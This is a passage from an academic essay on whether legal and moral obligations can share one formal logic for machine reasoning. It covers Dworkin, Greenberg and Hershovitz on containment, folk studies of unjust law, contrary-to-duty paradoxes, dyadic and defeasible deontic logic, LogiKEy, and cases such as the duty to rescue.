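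Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, criticises the search for one moral principle that explains why people are obliged to respect queues, offside rules and laws. Adams argues that most social norms can be considered on their own terms, without always asking whether somebody's moral rights are at stake. If that is right, some laws might give people real reasons to act that don't fit neatly on a scale of moral duties.

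### Dworkin's single system

Other philosophers put law inside morality, and the best known is Ronald Dworkin. For most of his career, he argued that what the law requires depends partly on moral facts. In *Jurisprudence for Hedgehogs*, Waldron (2013) reads him as claiming in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that law is a branch of morality, which Waldron calls a bolder and more radical position. *Dworkin in His Best Light* (2024) disputes that reading of Dworkin's career and notes that he saw *Justice for Hedgehogs* as a supplement to his earlier work.

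*Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2022) quotes Dworkin's view that legal rights are a special branch of political rights. They are special because people can properly have them enforced on demand, through courts and similar institutions, with no further legislation. A tenant who wants her deposit back can go to court today, but a homeless man, who may have just as good a moral claim to a flat, has to wait in many countries for parliament to act. Dworkin offered this view as an alternative to what he called the two-systems picture, in which people make the law, so its content could have been different, whereas nobody made morality, and it binds everyone.

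Dworkin separates legal duties from other moral duties by how people may enforce them, not by how much they weigh. His view is probably the closest that a major legal philosopher comes to what Bringsjord's group needs, but it doesn't give them their ranking. The duty not to murder and the duty to display a parking permit are both legal, but the first is extremely weighty and the second is trivial. The duty to visit a dying parent is also weighty, but no court should enforce it.

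Dworkin's main argument for treating law as part of political morality isn't convincing. He claimed that if law and morality were separate systems, any account of how they were related would be circular, because either a legal norm or a moral norm would have to supply it. Greenberg points out that the question is how the two domains are connected, not what either one requires, so there is no reason to expect a norm from either to settle it. He also objects that Dworkin then starts by assuming that law is part of political morality, which is what positivists deny.

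Greenberg also objects that Dworkin can't give an obvious reason why courts shouldn't punish ordinary lies, which is that the duty not to lie isn't a legal duty. In Dworkin's view, legal duties simply are the duties that courts should enforce, so he would be saying that courts shouldn't enforce this duty because they shouldn't enforce it.

### Greenberg's theory of moral impact

Greenberg's *The Moral Impact Theory of Law* (2014) argues that legal obligations are, roughly, the moral obligations that result from the actions of legislatures, courts and agencies. These institutions change people's circumstances, for example by giving them new options or new expectations of one another, and those changes alter what people morally ought to do.

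A new tax shows how this might work. Before it exists, people perhaps have a vague duty to help pay for roads and hospitals, but no duty to pay any particular sum. An elected legislature then sets a rate, and an agency starts collecting the money and pursuing people who don't pay. Most people will now contribute, so it would be unfair for one person not to pay her share, and the legislature's decision also has some democratic standing. She therefore has a specific moral duty that she didn't have before, and on Greenberg's theory that is her legal duty.

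A legislature's actions can also have moral effects that nobody would call law. If a government orders people to harm a minority, its orders may create a duty to hide the victims. Greenberg excludes such cases by requiring that the obligation arise in what he calls the legally proper way. He thinks that law by its nature is supposed to improve the moral situation, so a duty to undo the harm a law has caused doesn't count as a legal duty. He admits that he has no complete account of the legally proper way. Crummey criticizes him on this point, arguing that it is hard to explain on this theory what makes legal obligations distinctively legal.

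The persecution example closely resembles the innkeeper's case. If the statute creates any moral duty for her, it is a duty to protect her guest, which isn't a legal one. And if she has no moral duty to report him, on this theory she has no legal duty to either. But Greenberg doesn't think every bad law fails this way. He thinks Proposition 13, the 1978 ballot measure that restricted property taxes in California, made the moral situation worse but still created legal obligations about how to assess those taxes.

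The containment claim, L p → M p, is therefore true by definition for Greenberg, if M stands for the right sort of moral obligation. He notes that theories like his can use either pro tanto obligations, which have real weight but can be outweighed by other considerations, or obligations that hold all things considered. Bringsjord's group would want the pro tanto version. Even then, they would have to drop the word "weakest", because a statute's moral impact can be slight or enormous. Greenberg counts the prohibition of killing as a legal obligation because the criminal law reinforces it and makes it more precise.

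This version of containment makes the law much harder to encode, because the text of a statute no longer determines what to write down. In *Smith v. United States*, a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and a statute increased the penalty for anyone who "uses ... a firearm" in a drug-trafficking crime. Trading a gun is using it in the ordinary sense, but Congress plausibly had in mind its use as a weapon. Greenberg would settle the question by asking what moral difference the statute's enactment made, given all the relevant considerations of democracy and fairness.

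A legal obligation might not match any meaning of the statute's text. Greenberg imagines a statute that clearly sets out one scheme for solving a community's problem. A dominant company misreads the statute early on, and most people end up joining a slightly different scheme. If fairness and the need for cooperation then outweigh the democratic reasons for the original scheme, he thinks people have a legal obligation to join the scheme that the legislature didn't choose. A programmer who encoded the statute as written would therefore encode the wrong obligation.

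### Hershovitz and the word "legal"

Hershovitz holds a similar view but draws a more drastic conclusion. He thinks legal practices create no distinctively legal obligations, and that at best they create moral ones, some of which people label "legal". He therefore wants philosophers to stop asking which facts determine our distinctively legal obligations.

Hershovitz argues for this with a series of everyday cases. In one, a couple rent a beach house and find a list of rules on the wall. One rule says "No smoking". The owner has a right to decide whether people smoke in her house, so the rule probably gives them a moral obligation not to. Another says "Have fun!" and gives them no obligation. Hershovitz thinks the moral facts explain everything here, with no separate "rental house" obligation to have fun.

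Hershovitz treats promises the same way. If a mobster promises to murder someone's cousin, he has no obligation to do it. Other mobsters are wrong if they think his word binds him, and they would still be wrong if they called the obligation promissory rather than moral. Hershovitz would presumably say that an official who thinks the innkeeper has to report her guest is making much the same mistake.

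The comparison with promises raises another problem for giving legal obligation its own rank in the hierarchy. "Promissory" describes where an obligation came from, not how strong it is, and a promise to donate a kidney matters more than a promise to water a neighbour's plants. If "legal" works the same way, it doesn't determine an obligation's rank either, and a legal duty with no moral weight would have no rank at all.

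### The positivist reply

Positivists object to the views of Greenberg and Hershovitz by pointing to unjust laws. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American federal marshals to arrest people accused of escaping from slavery. These arrests were gravely unjust, but it still seems correct to say that the marshals had a legal obligation to make them, as Hershovitz concedes. Abolitionists attacked the statute for what it legally required, which would have been difficult if it had legally required nothing.

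Greenberg can answer that the marshals had a paper obligation. Everyone can then accept that American legal institutions recognised a duty to make the arrests and that the marshals had no moral duty to make them. The only remaining dispute is over which of these facts the phrase "legal obligation" describes. Greenberg thinks that using the word "obligation" when nobody is bound adds no clarity. A positivist will say that if the innkeeper's lawyer told her she had no legal duty and the police arrived the next morning, he would have seriously misled her.

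The positivist seems to be right about usage, since people usually consult lawyers to find out what officials will hold them to. But Greenberg's question about texts with several meanings still needs an answer. Hart would look to the practice of judges. If they agree in following the literal wording, that wording determines the obligation, and if they have no settled practice, the law is indeterminate on that point. Some legal systems also direct judges to moral standards, for instance by banning cruel punishment, and Hart's theory allows for this.

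The positivist can say something similar about hard cases in court. Hershovitz's later book, *Law is a Moral Practice*, uses *King v. Burwell*, a 2015 case about health insurance subsidies, to argue that judges must rely on their moral views. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on the book replies that most of the majority and dissenting opinions in that case was about what the statute meant. If moral judgement did decide the case, that may only show that it had no right legal answer, so the judges had to use something else.

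Someone encoding both law and morality can keep legal obligations (L) and moral obligations (M) separate without deciding whether an L with no matching M should be called an obligation. But she can't adopt Greenberg's meaning of "legal obligation" to make every L an M and then fill her database by copying out statutes.

### What ordinary people count as law

Legal positivists and natural law theorists both say that their view fits the ordinary concept of law. Raz, for example, objected that natural law theory fails to explain that concept because it excludes obvious examples of law, such as racially discriminatory laws. Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020) tested these claims in three studies in *The Folk Concept of Law*, and had expected the results to support positivism.

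Flanagan and Hannikainen took their method from research on words like "scientist". Most people agree that a researcher who runs experiments but has no interest in the results is a scientist in one sense, yet ultimately not a true scientist. They wanted to know whether people think of wicked laws the same way.

The first study used students at Maynooth University in Ireland who hadn't taken legal philosophy. The paper reports 218 participants, although its main statistical tests cover 230. The students read about Figuria, an imaginary state with a law-abiding population and a constitution that gives an elected assembly unlimited power. The assembly, motivated by a belief in white supremacy, follows the correct procedure and bans marriage between people of different races. The students then rated two statements from 1 to 7. One was that there is a sense in which the statute is law. The other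 was that, when you think about what it really means to be a law, the statute is not truly a law.

Their average rating was 4.16 for the first statement, which doesn't differ reliably from the midpoint of 4, and 4.50 for the second, which does. So they were divided on whether the ban was law in any sense, but leaned towards saying that it wasn't truly law.

In the second study, another 172 students each rated one immoral statute and one acceptable one. The immoral statutes included sterilising people with below-average IQs and barring women from owning property. The acceptable ones included random tax audits and a ban on flammable nightclothes for children. The immoral statutes received an average rating of 3.76 for "there is a sense in which it is law" and 4.74 for "not truly a law". The acceptable statutes averaged 5.16 and 3.74.

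In the third study, 300 people recruited online, half from the political left and half from the right, read statutes on divisive topics such as assisted suicide and drug use. Most of them counted even the statutes they might be expected to oppose as law. Flanagan and Hannikainen sorted the answers into these patterns:

| Answer | Grossly unjust statutes (first two studies) | Controversial statutes (third study) |
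|---|---|---|
| Law, and truly law | 26% | 57% |
| Law in a sense, but not truly law | 30% | 23% |
| Not law in either sense | 35% | 12% |
| Hard to interpret | 10% | 8% |

They conclude that people intuitively hold a weak natural law view, in which only serious wickedness makes a rule less of a law. This is roughly the position of the German jurist Gustav Radbruch. They emphasise that 64% of answers about grossly unjust statutes fell into the second and third rows, contrary to positivism.

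The same table can also be read in a more positivist way, since its first two rows add up to about 55% who thought a grossly unjust statute was law in at least some sense. A positivist could say that "truly a law" is partly a term of praise, like "a true friend", and that people were withholding the praise without denying that the statute was valid. Flanagan and Hannikainen have evidence against the idea that students were simply expressing disapproval. Half the students in the first study could also express it by answering a separate question about whether the marriage ban was immoral, and this made no detectable difference to their answers about law.

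The ratings for the acceptable statutes are a bigger worry. The average rating for "not truly a law" was 3.74, barely below the midpoint, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual level. These students weren't confident that an ordinary statute on tax audits was truly a law, which suggests that the question puzzled many of them. The contrast between acceptable and immoral statutes is still informative because the same wording applied to both, but averages this close to the midpoint are weak evidence for a precise theory of law.

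Data about people's intuitions can test a philosopher's claim about what ordinary people mean by "law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* distinguishes using intuitions as a guide to the concept of law from using them as a guide to law itself. The second use is much less reliable, since people can be wrong about what law is. Flanagan and Hannikainen accept that a positivist may depart from ordinary usage for good theoretical reasons, and claim only that positivists now have to defend doing so.

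The studies also didn't ask whether anyone had an obligation to comply with the statutes, so they don't test containment directly. An experiment in PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* comes closer to testing it. Participants read about acts such as abandoning a shopping cart or burning a flag in fictitious countries, where the act was illegal in some versions and legal in others. They judged people who did the same thing as less moral when it was against the law. Many people may therefore assume that breaking the law is at least slightly wrong in itself. A survey can't settle whether they are right, because that is a moral question.

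## Can one logic express both legal and moral rules?

The claim that law and morality can share one logic requires only a formal language and rules of inference that suit both a statute and a moral code. It does not depend on whether breaking the law is wrong in itself. Standard deontic logic (SDL), the obvious candidate, suits neither statutes nor moral codes because it cannot adequately represent what people ought to do after they have done something wrong, and much of both law and morality deals with such situations.

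### When someone has already broken a duty

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because someone has broken another obligation, as when a man who has damaged his neighbour's fence has to pay for it. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm, whose classification of good and bad acts lies behind EH, gave an example that SDL can't represent properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his four sentences, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

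1. Jones ought to go. O g
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. O(g → t)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. ¬g → O¬t
4. He doesn't go. ¬g

All four could easily be true together. But SDL derives a contradiction from them:

5. O g → O t (from 2, by K)
6. O t (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by D)

Lines 7 and 8 can't both be true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a moral example of the same form. On Monday a woman promises to help a friend on Friday. She ought to keep the promise, and it ought to be that if she keeps it, she doesn't apologise on Saturday. If she breaks it, she ought to apologise on Saturday. She breaks it, so in SDL it follows that she both ought and ought not to apologise.

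*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the person's consent. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay. Its agreement with the customer also obliges it to keep the data if it processes them lawfully. The researchers wrote these rules in standard deontic logic (SDL), and added the fact that the company had processed some data unlawfully. A theorem prover found a contradiction. When they asked whether anyone had an obligation to kill Mary, a name in the database, the prover also found a proof that someone did.

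Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) compares ways of formalising a version in which a man ought not to steal, ought to be punished if he does, and steals. Writing the rule about punishment as O(steal → punish) avoids the contradiction, but that formula already follows from the ban on stealing, O¬steal. O(steal → medal) also follows from it, so a code that only banned theft would also require, in this sense, that thieves get medals.

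Giving up D isn't enough either. K and the other rules of SDL still produce both obligations about the apology, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these rules then make everything obligatory. They also imply that the woman ought both to keep her promise and to apologise for breaking it.

### Obligation given a condition

Dyadic deontic logic, one of the most popular repairs, adds a condition to the obligation operator, so that O(q/p) means "q is obligatory, given p". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, the model ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An ordinary obligation, O q, has a trivially true condition, so it is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

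The same ranking works for the promise and the data:

| Rank | The promise | The personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Best | She keeps it and doesn't apologise | The company processes them lawfully and keeps them |
| Middle | She breaks it and apologises | The company processes them unlawfully and erases them |
| Worst | She breaks it and doesn't apologise | The company processes them unlawfully and keeps them |

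Worlds with a needless apology or erasure can rank anywhere below the best. In the best worlds the woman keeps her promise, so she ought to keep it. In the best of the worlds where she breaks it, she apologises, so she ought to apologise given that she breaks it. These obligations don't clash because they depend on different sets of worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote the GDPR example in system E, a dyadic logic by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, and the contradiction disappeared.

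However, this logic doesn't allow anyone to infer O q from p and O(q/p), so we can't use it to conclude that the woman ought to apologise. The inference can lead to strange results. Suppose a man is going to kill his mother. If he kills her, he ought to do it gently, but it would be strange to conclude that he now has an obligation to kill her gently, since he could still leave her alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many supporters of dyadic logic therefore allow the inference only when the condition is settled. Once Friday has passed, the woman can no longer keep her promise, so she ought to apologise. The company's duty to erase the data likewise becomes unconditional once it has processed them unlawfully.

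José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a dyadic logic that separates ideal obligations from actual ones. It treats people's decisions as settled facts that partly determine their actual obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a woman who ought to go somewhere would have an actual obligation to apologise as soon as she decided not to go, although nobody can get out of a duty by deciding to break it. This would be a serious fault in a machine, because the machine could drop a duty from its plans just by planning to violate it.

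The promise and data examples are good evidence that one logic can express both legal and moral rules, because standard deontic logic (SDL) fails on both for the same reason and the same repair works for both.

### What law needs

Benzmüller and colleagues name two basic requirements for a logic for law. It must handle exceptions, and it must handle both rules that define things and rules that tell people what to do.

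Handling exceptions requires *defeasible rules*, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. Suppose one rule requires drivers to stop at a red light and another lets ambulances on emergency calls go through. In SDL, "red light → O stop" implies that the ambulance must stop too, so a programmer would have to write the exception into the first rule and revise that rule whenever the legislature added another exception.

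When legal rules conflict, lawyers rank them. Three old maxims are that higher law prevails over lower, later law over earlier, and specific law over general. The maxims can conflict too, for example when the earlier of two statutes is the more specific. Courts then often apply the specific one, but they may decide that the legislature meant the later one to replace it.

Moral rules also have exceptions, and the more specific rule often wins. "Don't read other people's letters" gives way when someone asks for help reading hers. But nobody thinks that a moral rule wins because it is newer or comes from a higher body. A later promise to one friend doesn't cancel an earlier promise to another. So the grounds for ranking rules differ between law and morality, though a logic can represent both rankings with the same symbol for "is stronger than".

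Powers are harder to express with O and P. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he gave each one a counterpart in the position of another person:

| One person has | Another person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | A landlord has a claim to rent, which the tenant has a duty to pay |
| Privilege | No claim that she refrain | An owner may walk across her own field |
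| Power | Liability | A landlord can end a lease by giving notice |
| Immunity | Disability | A constitution prevents parliament from abolishing a citizen's vote |

A logic of obligation can represent claims and privileges if it records who owes what to whom. A power is an ability to change such relations, which differs from permission. When an agent sells a painting for less than the owner allowed, the sale can still bind the owner if the buyer had no way of knowing about the limit. In that case, the agent had the power to sell at that price but not the permission. Conversely, nobody forbids a twelve-year-old to write a will, but in most countries she has no power to make a valid one.

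Powers may not be unique to law, since promising looks like a moral power. By making a promise, a woman gives herself a duty, and she gives her friend both a claim and a power to release her. Consent is similar, since it can make surgery permissible when it would otherwise be assault. There seem to be moral immunities too. For example, an officer can't give a soldier a moral duty to shoot prisoners by ordering him to.

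Legal and moral rules differ mainly in who can make them. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, note that legislation, court decisions and contracts often make legal ought-sentences true, whereas nobody brings a principle of general morality into force by announcing it.

Law also contains *constitutive rules*, which make one thing count as another. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay, Herzig and colleagues, 2013) gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, cars count as vehicles in an institution concerned with traffic. A ban on vehicles in a park can't be applied to a scooter until a rule or judge settles whether it is a vehicle. Davide Grossi has suggested treating obligations as a special case of constitutive rules, so that p is obligatory when failing to do p counts as a violation. This is close to Anderson's reduction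 of obligation to necessity.

Morality relies on constitutive rules whenever it depends on convention. In some settings a nod counts as a promise, and in some houses refusing food counts as an insult. But torture is cruel however any institution classifies it, so morality probably depends less on constitutive rules than law does.

Burdens of proof are more distinctively legal. A criminal court must acquit unless the prosecution proves its case to the required standard. A program that infers "not proved" from a lack of evidence has to withdraw this conclusion when the evidence arrives. In ordinary logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion, so the program needs a *non-monotonic* logic, in which they can. People do something similar when they give a friend the benefit of the doubt, but they have no official standard of proof or deadline for a verdict.

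Many legal systems also treat whatever the law doesn't forbid as permitted, at least for private citizens. In SDL this is true by definition, since P p means ¬O¬p. In law it is a rule that a system can adopt for some people and not others. In many countries, for instance, officials may search a home only if a law authorises it. Broersen and colleagues note that deontic logicians now also study explicit permissions, permissions that make exceptions to existing duties, and permissions that work like constitutional rights by limiting what lawmakers can forbid. SDL's definition fits morality better, because it is hard to see what an act would need to be morally permissible beyond not being morally wrong.

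### What morality needs

A moral logic needs to represent supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, and it can do so with operators for the least and the most that a person can acceptably do. Hilpinen and McNamara describe an older approach by the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that an act is meritorious exactly when omitting it is excusable. He ranked excusable acts below neutral, which implies that not running into a burning building to rescue someone is slightly bad, and that seems too harsh.

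Statutes mostly deal with what people must or may do, but law also covers some supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty. Many countries give medals for bravery, and the rules for awarding them have to describe such acts. So a logic for law may need the same operators for supererogation as a logic for morality.

Moral dilemmas are another reason to look beyond SDL. If a person can have two obligations but be unable to meet both, D is false for those obligations. Philosophers disagree about whether this ever happens in morality, but it clearly happens in contract law. A singer who signs contracts to perform in two cities on the same night is bound by both, and she will probably have to pay damages for the performance she misses.

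Moral reasoning often involves weighing considerations that have no fixed ranking. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that which one prevails depends on the case. Helping an injured stranger matters more than keeping a promise to meet for lunch, but a promise to deliver urgent medicine matters more than helping someone with a grazed knee, so "helping is stronger than promising" fails as a general rule. Several weak reasons can also combine to outweigh a strong one, even if none of them could alone, and a ranking of single rules can't represent this.

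Judges also weigh competing interests, for example when a newspaper's freedom of expression conflicts with an actor's privacy. So law combines fixed priorities with weighing, while morality has few fixed priorities, if any. A logic that covered only the three legal maxims would be too simple for either law or morality.

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that there are any moral rules to rank. He argues that a fact can be a reason to do something in one case and no reason in another. In his example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Someone who believes in moral rules can add "unless the lender stole it", but Dancy doubts that the list of exceptions would ever be complete.

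The American philosopher John Horty replies that a logic of defeasible rules already allows one fact to cancel the force of another. The example of the stolen book therefore shows at most that moral rules have exceptions. To conclude that morality has no rules, Dancy would also have to argue that nobody could list all the exceptions.

If Dancy is right, moral verdicts on particular cases could still follow a logic, but there would be no moral code for a programmer to write down. This is less of a problem for law. Legal rules may have endless exceptions in practice, but a legislature wrote them, so a programmer can at least start from the text.

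| Feature | Law | Morality | How well the contrast holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties after a breach | Erasing data, paying fines | Apologising, making amends | No contrast |
| Ranked rules | Rank, date and specificity | Specificity and importance | The grounds differ, but the notation can be the same |
| Powers and immunities | Contracts, leases, constitutions | Promises, consent | Weak, though only law has legislators |
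| Counts-as rules | Very common | Common where conventions matter | A difference of degree |
| Burdens of proof | Official standards and deadlines | Informal benefit of the doubt | Fairly strong |
| Permission by silence | Depends on the legal system | Apparently true by definition | Strong |
| Acts beyond duty | Rare | Central | A difference of degree |
| Unresolvable conflicts | Clear cases in contract law | Disputed | Weak, and the clearer cases are legal |
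| Weighing | Alongside fixed priorities | Mostly without them | A difference of degree |
| Written rules | Statutes and judgments | Possibly none | Strong, but about content, not logic |

The contrasts between law and morality show that a shared logic has to be much richer than standard deontic logic (SDL), but most of them are too weak to show that the two need separate logics.

### When a machine only reports a code

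A programmer also has to decide whether the machine is giving orders or describing them. Hilpinen and McNamara use the example of an evacuation of the Florida Keys before a hurricane. When the county authorities say that everyone must leave, they create an obligation by giving an order, which is neither true nor false. A radio reporter who repeats their words expresses a normative proposition, which is true if the authorities have given the order and false if they haven't.

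The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that norms and normative propositions have different logics. Let α be a particular code, and let O_α p mean "code α makes p obligatory". D would then say:

O_α p → ¬O_α ¬p

Under axiom D of deontic logic, if p is obligatory, then ¬p is not obligatory. The axiom can fail for statements about what a legal code requires. Suppose a city requires shops to display their licences in the front window, and a later fire regulation in the same code requires them to keep that window clear. A legal database that lists both requirements is accurate, even though the code is badly drafted. Alchourrón and Bulygin kept D for norms themselves, because someone who commands both p and ¬p is giving inconsistent commands.

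They made a similar point about permission. If a code has gaps, "the code doesn't forbid p" can be true while "the code permits p" is false.

A reporting machine that gives up D also needs to limit what it infers. Otherwise, K would let it infer from the conflicting shop-window regulations that the city requires everything, as with the broken promise. The machine could avoid this by reporting what each regulation requires separately. But if it also had to arrange the window, it would have to choose between the regulations, because no window can satisfy both.

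Hilpinen argues that a single logic is enough for orders and reports, because they have the same content and differ in how the speaker uses it. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, instead works out separate axioms for each.

On either view, the distinction doesn't separate law from morality, since a program can report what Kant's ethics requires just as it can report a tax code. But an inconsistency in a statute may be a drafting mistake visible in the text, whereas a supposed inconsistency in morality may only show that someone has got morality wrong. This makes it more tempting to keep D for morality.

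### Logics built around rules

Several logics start from explicit rules instead of ideal worlds. In defeasible deontic logic, a programmer might write the traffic rules like this, with ⇒ for "normally implies" and > for "is stronger than":

r1: red light ⇒ O stop

r2: red light, emergency call ⇒ P ¬stop

r2 > r1

In a simple version, a rule applies when its conditions hold. The program accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it loses to a stronger one. For an ordinary driver, only r1 applies, so she has to stop. For an ambulance driver on an emergency call, both rules apply, and r2 overrides r1. The same form could handle a promise to meet for lunch that conflicts with helping an injured stranger. The program works the same way whether r2 is stronger because of its date, its wording or its moral importance.

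Defeasible rules can hide wrongdoing, though. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac used them to solve the contrary-to-duty paradox, and in his system the woman who breaks her promise doesn't acquire an obligation not to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may confuse defeat with violation. Unlike the ambulance driver, the woman has broken a duty. A machine that treated every breach as an exception would never detect wrongdoing. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo have proposed a separate notation for breaches, in which p ⊗ q means that p is obligatory and that q becomes obligatory if p is violated.

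Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a set of norms as a list of pairs. The pair (a, b) means "if a, then b", but it isn't a formula that could be true or false. In the simplest version, a program derives everything that follows from the facts, collects b from every pair whose a is among the results, and adds whatever follows from the collected items. Given the pairs (collision, stop) and (promise, keep) and the fact that a collision has occurred, the output is that the driver stops. Broersen and colleagues class this as a logic of normative propositions because it describes what a given set of norms requires.

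The broken promise example requires a refinement of the logic. The code contains the pairs (⊤, keep), (keep, don't apologise) and (don't keep, apologise), where ⊤ stands for something trivially true, and the woman doesn't keep her promise. The simplest version of the logic outputs that she should keep it and apologise, which is the odd result that SDL gave. A later version discards as few pairs as needed to make the output consistent with the facts. It drops (⊤, keep) and outputs only the apology. A system that has to record the breach would also need to save the original output.

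LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues propose, doesn't require the designer to settle on any of these logics. It has a layer for logics, a layer for legal and ethical theories, and a layer for applications, and a problem in a higher layer can send the designer back to change a lower one. All of it runs inside *higher-order logic*, a very expressive language that can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things. To add a deontic logic, the designer translates its truth conditions into this language. SDL's obligation operator, for example, becomes:

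O p = λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

Here λw makes O p a property of worlds, and R w v means that v is acceptable from w. So O p holds in a world if p holds in every world acceptable from it. Existing theorem provers can then work with SDL, and the designer can replace SDL with system E by changing the definition. Embedding system E takes about 30 lines of code.

The same framework can express moral theories. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to accepting that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The argument starts from the point of view of an agent who says "I", so they had to add a logic for words whose reference depends on the speaker. They also found and fixed some minor problems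 in the argument.

### Does a universal language prove too much?

LogiKEy can represent a data protection law and a theory of human rights in one language. A sceptic can argue that this does little to show that law and morality share a logic, because higher-order logic can express practically any system of rules, including the rules of bridge. Engineers also use the same kind of theorem prover to verify computer hardware, which doesn't show that a circuit and a theory of rights have much in common.

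The LogiKEy case studies support the sceptic in one respect, because they used different deontic logics (logics of obligation) within the same host language. Benzmüller and colleagues used system E for the data protection example, while Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic for Gewirth's ethical theory. Benzmüller and colleagues say that the search for the most suitable deontic logic is still open.

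In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) shows that little of the moral content comes from the logic. Singh formalised Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws, again using Carmo and Jones's logic. A program that searches for counterexamples confirmed that the principle doesn't follow from the logic, so Singh added it as an axiom. The resulting system proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible, but only with definitions of both and the assumption that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it.

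Higher-order logic, with a suitable deontic logic embedded in it, can probably express both legal and moral rules. The triviality objection doesn't refute this claim, but it does show that a common host language isn't evidence that law and morality are alike. A more interesting claim would be that one particular logic of obligation, chosen before anyone knows whether it will encode legal or moral rules, gives the right inferences for both.

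Contrary-to-duty obligations provide some evidence for this stronger version, since dyadic logic handles the apology and the erasure equally well. But games have these obligations too. A footballer mustn't handle the ball in open play, and if he does, the referee should award a free kick. Law and morality seem to share something here that any system of rules needs if people sometimes break them.

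One host language may be enough for an engineer, who can use it to encode a statute and a moral code together, search for contradictions, and try several logics without building a new theorem prover for each. The drawback of this generality is that higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this is often not a problem in practice. Some of the logics they host, including the basic version of system E, are decidable.

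In 2019, LogiKEy's support for the features most characteristic of law was its least developed part. Benzmüller and colleagues say input/output logic and formal argumentation can handle exceptions and constitutive rules, but they had run only first experiments with input/output logic and left formal argumentation for future work. Their data protection example tests what happens after a breach, but not whether the system can determine which of two statutes prevails or whether a contract is valid.

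## What follows when law and morality give different answers?

A programmer who writes a statute and a moral code in the same formal language will soon find places where they disagree. The law may have no rule about something morally required, or it may forbid something harmless, require something wrong, or set an exact limit where the moral difference is only a matter of degree. These disagreements don't all count against the same claim. A case can refute containment, the claim that every legal obligation is also a moral one, without showing that law and morality can't share a logic.

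### No legal duty to rescue

In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man had drowned after jumping into a water-filled trench at a strip mine. His widow claimed that John Bigan, who ran the mine, had talked him into jumping and then let him drown. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that even if this was true, Bigan had no legal duty to pull him out. Most common-law jurisdictions still impose no general duty to rescue strangers, though they make exceptions, for example for parents and people who caused the danger. Section 323c of Germany's Criminal Code does impose a general duty. Someone who fails to help in an accident or emergency can go to prison for up to a year if help was necessary and could reasonably be expected of them.

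Let h stand for "Bigan helps". Pennsylvania law did not require Bigan to help (¬L h), but on almost any moral view he was obliged to (M h). Containment runs only from law to morality, so this case does not contradict it. The two formulas are also consistent with each other, so the case does not contradict the shared-logic claim either.

If the programmer merges the codes under a single O, they can contradict each other. SDL defines "it is permissible that Bigan doesn't help" as ¬O h, so if she enters this legal permission alongside the moral duty, her database contains both O h and ¬O h. This is a contradiction even without D, the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. She could avoid it by leaving out the law's permissions, but the merged code would then lose some that matter a great deal, such as a constitutional right to criticise the government.

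### Harmless offences

A delivery van has stopped in a narrow street with a solid white line down the middle, and is blocking the lane. Nobody is coming the other way, and the driver behind could steer round the van in a few seconds. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. Under a traffic code without this exception, the driver has to wait or break the law.

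Let c stand for "the driver crosses the line". The law forbids crossing (L¬c). Crossing seems morally harmless, so she has no moral duty not to cross (¬M¬c). But by containment, L¬c implies M¬c, which contradicts ¬M¬c. This contradiction doesn't depend on D. Treating the moral duty as weak doesn't help either, because the driver doesn't seem to have even a weak one.

So the blocked lane is a more direct problem for containment than a tyrant's decree. A defender of containment has to find something at least slightly wrong with crossing the line. The risk that drivers will misjudge their own exceptions is a good reason to have the rule, but hardly a reason for this driver to wait if she can see a long way down an empty road. If that argument fails, the defender has to claim that breaking the law is slightly wrong in itself.

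### Laws that require wrongdoing

Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a marshal who refused to execute a warrant for someone accused of escaping from slavery faced a fine of $1,000. The Act commanded ordinary citizens to help when marshals called on them. It barred the accused from testifying and paid the commissioner who heard the case $10 for sending the person into slavery and $5 for refusing.

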